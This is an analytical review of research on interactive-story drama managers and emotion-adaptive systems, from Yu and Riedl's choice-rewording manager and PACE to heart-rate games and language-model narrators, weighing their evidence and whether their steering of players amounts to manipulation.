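The 2014 article gives good evidence for the prediction. A second player model was trained on people's ratings of the story so far, because the same scene can please or disappoint depending on what came before it. For this experiment, Yu and Riedl removed all player choice and had the manager pick every plot point. Thirty-three people each read ten random stories and ten chosen for them, without being told which were which. The average rating was 2.94 for the random stories and 3.89 for the chosen ones. In a separate experiment, a version of the model that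 ignored the order of events produced no significant gain.

Yu and Riedl (2015) then combined the two models in *Optimizing Players' Expected Enjoyment in Interactive Stories*. Aiming for the ending the player would like best turned out to be risky. Suppose a player would rate one ending 5, the ending next to it 1, and every ending on the other side of the story 4. If the manager steers towards the 5 and the player resists at the last fork, the player gets the 1. Under the new rule, the manager multiplies each story's predicted rating by the probability that the player will reach it, and aims for the story with the largest product. If it can get the player to the 5 40% of the time and to a 4 70% of the time, the products are 2.0 and 2.8, so it aims for the 4.

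The probability of reaching a story depends on the wordings. Yu (2015), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Personalized Drama Management*, his dissertation, gives the fitted formula for a fork with two branches:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.086 + 1.151a − 1.092b))

where a is the player's predicted rating of the best wording for the wanted branch and b is that of the worst wording for the other. If both ratings are 3, the formula gives a 57% chance of success. If the manager can find a wording rated 4 for its own branch and one rated 2 for the alternative, the chance is 92%.

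In the new tests each player read five unsteered stories from one book, then a steered story from the other.

| How the manager chose its target | Players | Average rating, unsteered | Average rating, steered | Wanted branch chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story with the highest predicted rating | 28 | 3.41 | 3.50 | 65.7% |
| Branch with the highest average predicted rating | 26 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 64.6% |
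| Rating × probability | 47 | 3.14 | 3.96 | 81.3% |
| Rating × probability, one option per branch | 50 | 3.28 | 3.74 | 70.8% |

Enjoyment rose under the new rule, and the rise was statistically significant even when every branch had just one option. Nobody read an unsteered sixth story, so part of the increase might come from switching to a new book after going through the same one five times. But the players in the first row also switched books, and their ratings barely changed. Their steered stories also scored significantly lower than those of players under the new rule. Steering probably made the stories more enjoyable, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

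The last column is weaker evidence about wording. The new rule avoids targets that players are unlikely to reach, so a high success rate partly reflects choosing targets that players would have reached anyway. In the first two rows, the manager didn't consider how likely players were to reach a target, and even with two options for the wanted branch, its success rate was close to that of random clicking. Showing only one option per branch lowered the new rule's success rate by about ten percentage points, which suggests that a fair part of the system's steering comes from listing a branch twice.

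### What players noticed

In 2013, Yu and Riedl expected players to still appear to have agency, but did not ask them about it. Yu's dissertation reports a later study that did. After five ordinary stories, players read a sixth that had no choices for one group, choices without steering for another, and choices with steering for a third. They all then answered 15 yes-or-no questions.

Among steered players, 95% felt in control of the things they wanted to control, compared with 83% of unsteered players and 23% of players given no choices. Fourteen percent of steered players felt that the system had pushed them towards an ending, compared with 30% of unsteered players. Similarly, 29% of steered players and 43% of unsteered players said the system sometimes wanted them to pick particular choices. Yu concludes that the manager can guide people "without being noticed by the players."

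The groups were too small to establish that steering makes no difference to how players feel. Yu recruited 23 people for the steered group, though the reported percentages fit a group of 21. The dissertation's significance tests comparing steered and unsteered players are also unusable, because that column repeats the percentages from the group with no choices, apparently through a copying error. Still, nothing in the answers suggests that players could tell when the manager was steering them, and the unsteered players were, if anything, more suspicious.

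### An available option and an uninfluenced choice

In the 2014 article, Yu and Riedl write that their drama manager can "manipulate players into making optimal narrative choices without reducing player agency." They treat agency as the ability to take any branch, and they argue that players keep it because every branch always has at least one option on the screen.

Defenders of nudges rely on the same test, because a nudge leaves every option open. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, quotes Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch's reply that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing." In an example of theirs that Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, a driver who grudgingly wears a seat belt because the law requires it has still made a choice from a limited set, but someone who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal message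 has not made a choice. On this view, interfering with how a person weighs their options can take away their control over a choice even when every option remains available.

Rewording is much milder than a subliminal message, since the player can read every word and disagree. However, the player can't see how the manager selects the reasons it presents. Carlos may be in danger, which is a good reason to go after him, but the manager mentions it because this player responds to friendship. It offers money as the reason for the other trip because money doesn't motivate this player. A friend helping someone decide would make the best case for both trips.

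*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes a similar form of manipulation. People can respond to a nudge by reasoning for themselves, and a designer can rely on that reasoning to lead them to the designer's own ends. The player who chooses Carlos is thinking about the story and acting on something she cares about, and the drama manager relies on this to steer her.

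The fact that every option has to be worded somehow does not excuse using the wording to steer players. But it counts in favour of Yu and Riedl's manager that it aims for a story the player will probably enjoy, judging by the player's own ratings. *Manipulation* (2025), a book from Cambridge University Press, holds that most nudges are not manipulative, and that it is harder to object to a nudge when its ends are legitimate and it is fully transparent. In one later study, Yu told players that the first stories would train an AI system to give them a better experience, which disclosed the purpose but apparently not the rewording. The manager could also mark a branch as one that players with similar tastes had enjoyed. This would make the story a little less immersive, but players would then know why the software favoured that branch.

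The defence is weaker where the wordings change more than the emphasis. Yu writes that the new options contain no new information, but some of those listed in the dissertation's appendix do. At one fork, the player can search below the base camp or above it. In one option for going down, the player reads that most Yeti reports came from the canyon. In one for going up, the player reads that most of those reports are outdated and probably misleading. The manager's choice of wordings therefore affects what the player learns about the evidence. At another fork, a player who has found a red backpack can "retreat" or "stay there but keep silent", and both lead to the same plot point. When the manager shows two such options for the branch it is steering the player towards, the extra option gives the player no more control over the story.

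The software would also work with targets unrelated to the player's tastes. Yu suggests blending in the author's preferences, and accepts that ratings could fall for players whose tastes differ. The project began as a way to improve a training system for soldiers. The dissertation also proposes using the manager in online shopping to influence a customer's choices "if we have a selected product for the customer." The shop would then choose the target, though customers could still choose any product shown on the page.

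Counting options is even less informative in stories that a language model narrates. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark for such narrators, treats "narrative steering" as one of the narrator's two functions, alongside reacting sensibly to what the player does. The player can type anything, so no option is missing. Yet *Elsewise* (2026), which presents a tool for writing these stories, found that authors rated the agency in their own stories as only moderate. Allowing an action gives the player little power if the system does nothing meaningful with it. With a language model, even the author may not know what the system will do.

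## Keeping players on a chosen emotional curve: PACE

Yu and Riedl's later drama manager was designed to give players a story they would enjoy. A group at the University of Alberta wanted authors to be able to aim for specific emotions, such as making the player hopeful but slightly afraid by the time the heroine reaches a party. Their system, PACE (Player Appraisal Controlling Emotions), takes a target emotion curve from the author and chooses the events that should keep each player closest to it. The design is simple enough to follow by hand. We don't know whether it works, because the group measured whether players had fun and felt in control, but not whether they felt hopeful or afraid.

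### Tension curves and playstyles

Moe, Weyhrauch's manager from 1997, was one of the first to follow a curve. The story's author gave each event an intensity and specified how intense the story should be from start to finish. *Façade* works similarly. Its authors gave every plot point a tension value, and its manager picks the available one closest to the target. If the target is 7 and the available plot points have values of 3, 6 and 10, it picks the 6. Poo Hernandez (2015) points out in *Keeping PACE* that both systems assume an event affects every player alike. But a quarrel with a rival may delight one player and upset another.

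PaSSAGE (Player-Specific Stories via Automatically Generated Events) is designed to tell such players apart. It scores each player on five styles from tabletop role-playing games: fighter, storyteller, method actor, tactician and power gamer. Attacking a friendly character might raise the fighter score, and the manager then favours scenes that the author has marked as suitable for fighters. In *Player-informed Interactive Storytelling*, Thue (2007) compared PaSSAGE with two conventionally written stories in a study of 101 people. Some groups of players found the adaptive stories more fun, felt more influence over them and were keener to replay them. However, Thue compared eighteen overlapping groups in each of the study's two stages, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

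PAST (Player-specific Automated Storytelling) added a planner, software that works out a sequence of events leading to a goal. In its version of *Little Red Riding Hood*, the player can kill the wolf before it eats anyone. The planner can then revive the wolf or bring in the monster Grendel to take its place, and the manager picks whichever option suits the player's style.

Ramirez Sanabria (2013), in *Automated Planning and Player Modelling for Interactive Storytelling*, tested PAST on 320 people over several studies and concluded that it raised perceived agency. Most of the evidence is for the planner rather than the player model. In the first study, with the player model switched off, people who could break the plot rated their agency about 69% higher than people who could not. Two rounds of a second study added the player model and found no overall effect on agency or fun. In a third,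 with 34 people left after exclusions, agency ratings were about 30% higher with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). Some players also noticed when the system repaired the plot. One wrote that the return to the familiar tale "made me feel like my input in what happened next didn't matter".

### From a choice to a predicted feeling

In *A Call for Emotion Modeling in Interactive Storytelling* (2013), Poo Hernandez and Bulitko noted that such managers multiply the possible plots. An author can't read all of them to check how each one feels. The next year, in *Emotion-Based Interactive Storytelling with Artificial Intelligence*, Poo Hernandez, Bulitko and St. Hilaire proposed that the software predict the feeling instead.

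PACE bases its predictions on appraisal models of emotion, in which a feeling depends on what an event means for a person's goals. For example, the chance of getting something you want produces hope, and being certain of it produces joy. Several earlier programs had used such models to give feelings to fictional characters, and PACE applies one to the player.

The group tested PACE in *iGiselle*, a video game based on the ballet *Giselle*. The player controls a young dancer who wins the lead role that the company's director had promised to her rival, Beatrice.

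PACE begins with the player's style. Suppose there are three styles: following the story, showing off and being modest. The author marks each action according to how well it suits each style. After every choice, PACE moves the player's scores a quarter of the way towards those marks:

new score = old score + 0.25 × (mark − old score)

Warming up confidently in front of the class has marks of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. If a player with 0.5 on everything picks it, the score for showing off rises to 0.625 and the others stay the same. (That is the rule in the thesis's example. The formal statement of the algorithm simply adds the marks to the scores, and scales them all down if any exceeds 1.)

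The scores then determine how much the player wants each goal that Giselle might pursue:

d = D × s

Here s lists the player's style scores, D is a table of weights that the author supplies, and d lists the desirability of each goal. In an example from the 2014 paper, a successful career has weights of 2, 3 and 0 for the three styles. For a player with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, its desirability is 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.7. A fulfilling personal life has weights of 2, 0 and 3, which gives 2.8. PACE therefore treats this modest player as caring much more about Giselle's personal life than about her career.

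Next, the planner works out how the story could continue. For each continuation n, the author has supplied the probability P(g | n) that Giselle will reach goal g. PACE uses these numbers to predict four emotions:

- hope = Σ P(g | n) × d(g), over goals that the player wants and might reach
- joy = Σ d(g), over goals that the player wants and is certain to reach
- fear = −Σ P(g | n) × d(g), over outcomes that the player doesn't want and might get
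- distress = −Σ d(g), over outcomes that the player doesn't want and is certain to get

Unwanted outcomes have negative desirability, so the minus signs make fear and distress positive. Finally, PACE measures how far the predicted emotions e are from the author's targets e*:

deviation = √Σ(e − e*)²

It picks the continuation with the smallest deviation, shows the first event and repeats the process after the player's next choice.

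Poo Hernandez works through a scene in which the player has decided to go to a party and Giselle meets Beatrice there. Giselle can confront her rival or apologise. The manager makes this decision, although Giselle is the player's own character. This player likes to show off, and the thesis gives these figures:

| Goal | Desirability | Chance if Giselle confronts Beatrice | Chance if Giselle apologises |
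|---|---|---|---|
| Successful career | 1.79 | 50% | 40% |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.03 | 0% | 80% |
| Gaining attention | 0.76 | 70% | 20% |

The confrontation produces hope of 0.5 × 1.79 + 0 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.76 = 1.43, which the thesis prints as 1.45. The apology produces hope of 0.4 × 1.79 + 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.89. The author wants hope of 0.8 at this point, and 0.89 is closer, so Giselle apologises.

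A player who likes attention and doesn't mind conflict would presumably have preferred the confrontation. Suppose a second player hates conflict and cares little about attention, so that the three desirabilities are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.1. The same formula predicts hope of 0.32 from the confrontation and 1.42 from the apology. The confrontation is closer to 0.8, so PACE chooses it for this player. PACE is working as designed in both cases, because the author asked for moderate hope and PACE keeps hope moderate by withholding some of what the player wants.

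### Where the predictions can go wrong

The formulas miss some ordinary feelings. All three desirabilities in the party scene are positive, so the predicted fear is zero, even though the confrontation leaves a 50% chance that Giselle's career will fail. People usually fear losing what they want. An author could add a failed career as an unwanted outcome, but would have to think of every such case.

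The probabilities are also the author's estimates, whereas hope depends on what the player believes. A player who hasn't seen the script has no particular reason to put Giselle's chances at 50% rather than 80%.

*Designing Story-Centric Games for Player Emotion* (Harley, Rowe and colleagues, 2015) describes other ways an intended emotion may fail to appear. A threatening enemy won't frighten players who don't notice it, and may not frighten those who want to show their skill by beating it with a weak weapon. Emotions also fade quickly unless something renews them. A character's death may sadden the player only briefly unless, say, a companion then mourns the loss. Players also have feelings about their feelings, which PACE has no term for, as when they enjoy being afraid in a horror game.

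Appraisal models are safer for describing characters than players, because an author decides what a character wants but can easily be wrong about what a player wants. Fisher, Siler and Ware used hope and fear to plan characters' behavior in a virtual reality platform for training police in de-escalation (*Intelligent De-Escalation Training via Emotion-Inspired Narrative Planning*, 2022).

PACE can't detect such mistakes because it never checks what the player felt. Sensors could help, but Poo Hernandez notes that they measure only the current emotion, while choosing the next scene requires predicting how the player will feel.

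### Two studies of *iGiselle*

Poo Hernandez, Bulitko and Spetch (2015) implemented and evaluated PACE in *Keeping the Player on an Emotional Trajectory in Interactive Storytelling*, and the thesis describes two studies in detail. In the first, 294 psychology students played *iGiselle* for about 40 minutes. PACE learned from the player's own choices for 149 of them and used a fixed model taken from another player for the other 145. Everyone then answered 22 questions about fun, perceived agency and how believable they found the plot and characters.

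Poo Hernandez suspected that people were judging the game by different standards, some comparing it to a recent commercial game and others to fan fiction. So in the second study, 39 people played PAST first and rated *iGiselle* against it. The table gives average scores as a share of the maximum, with the borrowed model first and the player's own model second. Gamers are people who played games for at least an hour a week.

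| Players | Perceived agency | Fun | Believability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, gamers | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| First study, non-gamers | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
| Second study, gamers | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.26 | 0.62 / 0.52 |
| Second study, non-gamers | 0.52 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.44 | 0.68 / 0.65 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The gaps are wider in the second study, but its four groups averaged only about ten people, and gamers gave the personalised version lower scores on every measure.

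Poo Hernandez offers several explanations. Nobody had independently validated the numbers that the author supplied. The game also had only nine routes, with subtle differences between them. At one point the director proposes to Giselle, and the player can accept happily, accept hesitantly or ask for time to think. Some players may not have realised that their answer affected the later story, especially as they played only once.

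The choice of control group also limited what the studies could find. PACE followed the author's curve for both groups, so the comparison tested whether knowing the individual player helps, but not whether following a curve helps. Thue (2015) proposed a way to separate the effects of player-specific adaptation from those of adaptation in general. A borrowed model will also sometimes resemble the player's own, in which case people in both groups may see the same story.

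More importantly, neither study tested whether players felt the emotions on the curve, although the 2014 paper included a plan to ask about emotions. A player could have followed the curve perfectly and still rated the story low for fun, particularly if the curve called for distress. The questionnaire was poorly suited to sad stories. In *A Computational Model of Perceived Agency in Video Games*, Thue, Bulitko and colleagues (2011) checked fun questions from the same source and dropped the one about melancholy because its answers correlated poorly with the rest.

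### What perceived agency measures

The agency questions have a different weakness. In one, players say whether they agree that "My inputs had considerable impact on the events in the story". Someone who has played once can't really know, because they have seen only one version of events. Thue and colleagues found that answers to their six agency questions were highly consistent with one another. This suggests the questions measure a single thing, but it doesn't show that players with higher scores had more power over the story. Xu, Beeston and Denisova note that people still often conflate agency in games with similar concepts, such as autonomy.

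Thue and colleagues' own experiment separated how much agency players felt from how much they had. Every player had the same amount, whichever scenes the manager chose. A new version of PaSSAGE then tried to make players' decisions lead to outcomes they would like, because psychologists had found that people feel more in control when things turn out well. The researchers didn't tell the 141 participants that the story adapted to them. Players whose story matched the software's recommendation rated their agency 4.07 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.78 for the others, a statistically significant difference.

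The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the group with recommended stories included 15 people from the control group who had received the right story by luck. People with common tastes were probably more likely to be lucky, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The randomly assigned groups averaged 4.05 and 3.89, which was not a significant difference. Fun was about the same in every comparison.

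If liking the outcome makes people feel more in control, there was little reason to expect high agency scores from PACE, because a curve that calls for moderate hope can require the manager to give players less of what they want.

*Achieving the Illusion of Agency* (Fendt, Harrison and colleagues, 2012) took the opposite approach and removed players' power over the plot. Its monster-hunting story offered six choices, two of which changed the plot in the branching version. In a second version, no choice changed the plot, but the text acknowledged each one. Players who chose the forest and players who chose the mountains read about different journeys, then reached the same blocked path. Players' answers to four of five questions about agency did not differ significantly between the two versions. On the fifth, players of the branching version were more likely to believe that the story would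 have been different if they had chosen differently.

This doesn't prove that the two versions felt the same. Each group had only about 50 people, and women made up most of the branching group but few of the other. On most questions, the second version also did not score significantly higher than a third one that barely acknowledged choices. Still, the result suggests that people can feel fairly powerful in a story whose plot stays the same whatever they do.

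A manager could therefore raise players' perceived agency while reducing their actual agency. It could acknowledge each choice, avoid visibly blocking any action and bring about events the player likes, even if it had already fixed the ending. High scores for perceived agency, including those from Yu's steered players, are not evidence that the players were free.

What players believe about the software may also affect their ratings. In *Changes of User Experience in an Adaptive Game*, Foffano and Thue (2019) had 28 people play *Mario Kart Wii*, which gives better items to players who are falling behind. They told half the players before the main races that an AI manager adjusts the game, and told the rest afterwards. Knowing about the manager may have changed players' confidence in their ability to achieve their goals, and the effect may have depended on gender, but the study was small and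 exploratory. They also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers made claims about an AI manager that didn't exist. Women, but not men, reported less fun when they heard exaggerated claims.

Researchers could measure real agency more directly by taking each recorded session of *iGiselle*, changing one of the player's choices, running PACE again and counting how often the ending changes. With four choice points and ten endings, this would be modest work. They would still have to ask players about their emotions, ideally during the story, to find out whether the curve had any effect.

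### Whose curve is it?

Whether such steering is manipulation also depends partly on who sets the target. Unlike Yu and Riedl's later manager, PACE follows a curve that the author has drawn, and nothing in the algorithm requires that curve to be good for the player. In fiction this is usually harmless, since people who choose a tragedy don't expect the heroine to be happy throughout. PACE also creates hope by improving Giselle's prospects in the story, so on Noggle's account the hope is fitting as long as the author's probabilities are about right. However, both the 2014 paper and the thesis say the manager monitors players without their knowledge, so players can't take its influence into account.

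Poo Hernandez and colleagues also suggest uses outside entertainment. An instructor in neonatal emergency care could specify an emotional trajectory for trainees, and PACE would adapt the training scenario to keep them on it. Trainees have presumably agreed to some stress, and they benefit from learning to handle it. The researchers also mention that an audience's emotional response has implications for public policy decisions. A campaign could use PACE to influence such decisions without any new mathematics. In the lighthouse story, it could enter the closure of the coastguard station as an unwanted outcome and draw a curve on which fear peaks just before the vote.

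## Story systems that read the player's emotions, from Nevermind to language models

PACE predicted what players would feel but never checked whether they felt it. *Nevermind*, a horror game that began as a student project in 2011, checks throughout by recording the player's heartbeat with a chest strap. The player searches the minds of trauma patients for lost memories. Reynolds, the game's creator, explains in a conference poster also titled *Nevermind* (2013) that the game gets harder when the sensor detects arousal and returns to its easier state when the player calms down. CGMagazine's *Nevermind Preview* (2015) describes a dark kitchen where milk pours from a spilled bottle. The more the player worries, the deeper the milk gets and the slower the player wades. When the player takes a few deep breaths, the milk drains away and the player can reach the door.

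The game estimates stress from heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats. Suppose one player's heart beats at intervals of 0.80, 0.90, 0.78 and 0.92 seconds, and another's at 0.85, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.85. Both average about 71 beats a minute, but the second player's intervals are more even, which is a common sign of stress.

Fear makes the kitchen more dangerous, and the danger causes more fear. The player wins by breaking this cycle. The steering is hard to call manipulation because players put on the strap themselves, know what it does and succeed by resisting it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Keep Calm and Play On* (2015), Reynolds also wants to help players manage anxiety in everyday life, though there is "no gold standard" for measuring anxiety or for teaching people to conquer it. Players who learn to drain the kitchen have learned to control the game's estimate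 of their fear, but only a test outside the game could show whether that helps them before a job interview.

### Estimating tension without a sensor

Valve's 2008 game *Left 4 Dead* puts four players in a city full of zombies. Software called the AI Director decides when the zombies attack. In *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, Booth lists dramatic pacing among the Director's goals. The Director calculates each player's "emotional intensity" from events in the game. This figure rises when a zombie injures the player or dies close by, and falls when nothing is attacking.

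The Director sends in zombies until the figure peaks, keeps up the pressure for a few seconds, then holds most of them back. Once the figure falls, players rest for about half a minute before the attacks build up again. So *Left 4 Dead* eases off when it estimates that tension is high, whereas *Nevermind* increases the pressure. Thue and Bulitko formally describe the Director as a system that changes the consequences of players' actions. The same corridor may hold a crowd of zombies or be empty, depending on how the last few minutes went.

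### What the signals can reveal

Heart rate variability is evidence of arousal, meaning how worked up someone is. It can't distinguish terror from delight, and exercise or coffee can change it too. It also doesn't identify the cause, so the game may flood the kitchen because the player is worrying about an unpaid bill.

The Director scores players by what has happened to them, on the assumption that they all respond alike. Two players who take the same injuries get the same score, though one may be panicking and the other may be bored after a hundred games. However, the method needs no equipment and collects nothing about the player's body, and a mistake results only in a badly timed attack.

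Faces can suggest a particular emotion, but people can pose an expression or hide one. In *Fostering Emotional Perspective-Taking*, Fan, Harteveld and Sivak (2026) describe a virtual reality story they built, *Rekindle*, that relies on posed expressions. The player is a man recovering memories that a repressive regime has tampered with, and can collect each of ten memories only by making a suitable face. A police raid, for example, requires anger, fear or both. The game shows which emotions it detects in the player's face but not which ones the memory requires, so the player has to work out what the man would have felt.

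The headset tracks 70 facial movements, and the software sorts them into 21 emotions. Because some people's faces move less than others', each player starts a session by making seven exaggerated expressions, which set that player's maximum. This calibration corrects for faint expressions but not for nervous smiles.

Fan and colleagues propose an experiment comparing this version with the original but report no results. They also suggest adding a character, run by a language model, who would guide the player towards the required emotions. This would change the task considerably, because the player currently tries to understand someone else's feelings and the new character would try to influence the player's own. Among commercial games, they point to *Goodnight Universe* (2025), in which players can respond to some moments by looking happy or sad.

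A player's typed words can reveal both an emotion and its cause, as in "I'm afraid Ines will hate me". But players may be speaking in character, and software that treats an angry detective's lines as evidence of the player's own anger will misread people who are only acting.

### Stories written for one person

*Nevermind* can raise the level of the milk and *Left 4 Dead* can delay a crowd of zombies, but developers made the milk and the zombies in advance. Yu and Riedl likewise had to write every wording their manager could choose. A language model can write a sentence for one player just before they read it.

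*EmoNest* (Huang and Wu, 2025) combines language and vision models with a profile of the user to adapt the story, as it runs, to the user's emotional state and personal background. Huang and Wu promise engagement and "emotional resonance" in their abstract but give no sample size or test result there. EmoNest therefore illustrates what designers now want to build but doesn't show how strongly such stories affect people.

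*NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar design in more detail. The user types a few words about their mood and answers questions about tastes and comfort boundaries. In one example, a user who feels "stuck in a routine" gets a story about a burned-out worker who finds a map to a forgotten coastal village. The system records the user's choices and apparent emotions after each turn. It introduces a new place or a revelation if a scene drags on, and it forces a resolution after about 14 exchanges.

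Nine language models each ran stories for eight invented users, and three AI judges scored the results. Twelve people also rated stories based on their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with both groups. Across all nine models, the judges' average score for story quality was 3.71 out of 5 when the user was a film composer with a creative block, but 2.49 when the user was a sleepless new mother.

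Even the weak stories were usually grammatical and consistent. Their main fault was losing track of what the user was resisting, or turning the resistance into progress too quickly. For example, an exhausted mother who doesn't want cheering up might get a story whose heroine soon learns to cope. This mistake matters more than pushing an *Anchorhead* player towards the sewers, because the story is about the user's own life. The judges and participants rated how helpful the stories were, but the main results don't measure how anyone felt or behaved afterwards.

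### Emotional arcs without emotion sensing

Some systems try to evoke emotions without reading the player's. *All Stories Are One Story* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game system that takes a short story idea and one of six emotional arcs, such as "Man in a Hole", a fall followed by a rise. A language model writes a branching story graph and labels each story point Rise or Fall. It then rewrites the text to be more hopeful or more sombre, and the game turns each point into a dungeon room. Rooms on a falling stretch tend to have stronger enemies.

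Sixteen people played one game with an arc and one without. They rated their enjoyment at 5.26 out of 7 with the arc and 4.27 without it, a statistically significant difference. Thirteen picked out the game with the arc, which would happen by guessing only about one time in a hundred. But the arc version had also gone through an extra round of rewriting, and players described it as better written and more detailed, so they may have enjoyed the better prose rather than the rise and fall. In a computer analysis of the text, stories meant to rise or fall steadily were fairly flat.

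*SENSE* (Xia, Carrasco Velo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same six arcs in visual novels, which tell a story through pictures, dialogue and choices. The chosen arc governs the main path, and the language model determines how emotions should develop on the branches. When different choices lead to the same scene, the text has to fit all of them. If the player might have been either kind or cruel to a character, *SENSE* instructs the model to make that character's reaction "Unreadable," "Complex," or "Silent." The player can easily mistake this for subtle characterisation, but it hides the fact that the paths have merged.

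In a test with 18 players, 12 thought the SENSE story had a clearer emotional arc than one from an earlier generator. If players had picked at random, a result at least that favourable would occur about one time in eight. The players split nine to nine over which story they enjoyed more, and some liked the earlier generator's story for its chaotic transitions. All the stories in the project were about climate change. Xia and colleagues chose the topic partly because such games can raise social awareness, but they didn't measure anyone's views on it.

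Their text analysis also found that SENSE made the writing more clearly pleasant or unpleasant, with 23.6% of sentences falling outside the neutral range, compared with 15.3% for the earlier generator. But it barely changed how intense the writing was. This suggests a difficulty with adding a heart sensor, because the sensor would measure intensity, the part of emotion that SENSE controls least.

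### Bringing players back to the script

Players of a language-model drama can type anything instead of choosing from a menu, so they can wander away from the story. *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* turns the small steps of *From Role-Play to Drama-Interaction* into a list of events called a plot chain, and the software marks each event as complete or incomplete. After each message from the player, a language model updates the list and decides what the characters do next. If the player goes off track, the characters use a set of reply strategies to lead the conversation back. The scene ends only when every event is complete.

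Every fifth turn, the software also revises the list to suit the player's apparent emotions and intentions, changing or adding at most one event. In the test story, the player is a boy detective stuck in a railway station during a typhoon. When he asks Masako, a nervous passenger, whether someone in the room scares her, the software adds an event in which she hints at the contents of a secret note. The software also makes mistakes. After a player asked whether anyone liked tennis, it added a tennis court that didn't exist in the story.

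Ten volunteers and ten simulated players each tried three versions, for 60 sessions in total. Revising the plot raised the average score for the player's influence from 3.5 to 4.0 out of 5, and the score for how well characters responded to the player's intentions from 3.3 to 4.0. These ratings came from annotators, so they don't show how much influence the volunteers felt they had. The volunteers had also adopted personalities for the session, so the emotions the software detected may have been acted. The experiment didn't look for effects outside the story.

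### Systems that aim beyond the story

*Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI* (2026) introduces EROS, a generative system that adapts to individual preferences. In experiments with people, EROS evoked chosen emotions more effectively than leading general-purpose models did, but it is not specifically a storytelling system.

*StoryEcho* (2026) makes personalised stories for picky eaters, with the child as an actor, and aims to make children more willing to try foods they dislike. The aim is benign and the parents know about it. But only the parents have agreed to the lasting effect, and a small child may not realise that the story is meant to influence them.

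*Argumentation-Based Person-Tailored Storytelling for Older Adults* (2026) describes software that plans a story around a type of argument and the person's motivations. The software then analyses the finished text to identify its claim and premises, which makes the persuasion easier to inspect for anyone who sees the analysis. The design allows later stories to adapt to the person's feedback, but the study did not evaluate this.

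### What can go wrong at each stage

The main danger at the elicitation stage of the affective loop is that a game can use its estimate of a player's emotions to time sales offers as well as frights. Melhart and colleagues cite a review of 13 patents for making money from games, almost all of which used players' data to improve the timing and delivery of adverts or offers. A lawsuit accused Electronic Arts of adjusting difficulty to make players spend more on loot boxes, which are packs of random virtual items. The case ended in dismissal, but the incentive is easy to see. If *Left 4 Dead* had sold bandages for real money, its developer would have had a reason to make the Director attack when players ran out. The same estimates could also protect players, for instance by identifying those who show signs of addiction.

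Refusing to wear a sensor strap gives players limited protection from emotion sensing, because software can also infer emotions from keystrokes, voice and ordinary play, often without the player's knowledge.

Emotion detection can fail because the training data come from unrepresentative players. Early testers tend to be young and skilled, and the most devoted players supply the most data. A model built around the reactions of Western, neurotypical players may misjudge everyone else. Melhart and colleagues describe an autistic boy whom Xbox Live labelled a cheat because he played better than its system predicted. An adaptive horror story could keep getting scarier for a frightened player who shows little outward fear.

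They accept some secrecy at this stage because explaining every prediction could spoil a game that depends on uncertainty. But they limit this exception to predictions that only adjust the game, and they want companies to tell players clearly when predictions inform sales. The exception suits predictions used to time the arrival of a crowd of zombies, but it is less convincing for a story built from a user's account of her own exhaustion, even if the software changes only the plot.

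Players may get blamed for what an adaptive system produces. Latitude's text adventure *AI Dungeon* used language models developed by others, and the models sometimes produced sexual content that players hadn't asked for, including content about children. Latitude responded by flagging players and having people review private stories, even though the software had helped write them.

The loop also produces information that the player never supplied. A record of heartbeats is observed data, while "afraid of being abandoned" is an inference from it. Melhart and colleagues point out that the law often protects inferences less than the data behind them, although the inferences may be far more personal. Inferences may also be wrong, and players can hardly correct ones they have never seen. Melhart and colleagues discuss a proposed "right to reasonable inferences", under which a company would have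 to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether its methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The developer of a horror game could easily explain why fear is relevant, but would have more trouble showing that the game's estimate of fear was accurate.

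## Personalised AI stories about policy: the As-If Machine and letters from the future

Most tests of adaptive stories have measured whether people enjoyed them or felt in control, not whether the stories changed their views. In 2026 two groups of researchers used language models to produce stories about public policy, then asked people their views on the policy. In one project people wrote about their own lives, and their opinions changed, in one case substantially. In the other, parents read letters from the year 2050 and sympathised more with people living then, but their support for climate policy did not change.

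### How stories persuade

Both projects draw on research into narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. People who notice an attempt to persuade them tend to resist by thinking of counterarguments. Oschatz and Marker (2020) explain in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* that stories may get around this resistance because absorbed readers are less aware of the attempt. Attachment to a character may have a similar effect, because people argue less with someone they trust. A voter who reads about Ines searching the rocks for survivors is less likely to ask what a coastguard station costs to run than one who reads a leaflet about saving it.

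If the theory is right, stories persuade partly by suspending a kind of reasoning, which comes close to the definition of manipulation. But a story can also give people reasons they hadn't thought of, and the theory leaves open how much of the effect comes from each.

Researchers measure transportation with a questionnaire after the story. People rate statements such as "The narrative affected me emotionally" from 1 to 7. They also rate whether they could picture the scene, felt mentally involved and wanted to know how the story ended. Their score is the average of these ratings. It measures how absorbed people say they were, but doesn't show whether they would otherwise have argued back.

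Ordinary stories change minds. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments with films, television and radio. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, a story moved attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations on average, beliefs by 0.32, intentions by 0.30 and behaviour by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ, and a shift of 0.28 would put the average viewer above about 61% of the people who hadn't seen the story. The effects were about as large after a delay as straight afterwards. Stories can also persuade people without being made for that purpose, since programmes made to entertain moved people about as much as programmes made to educate.

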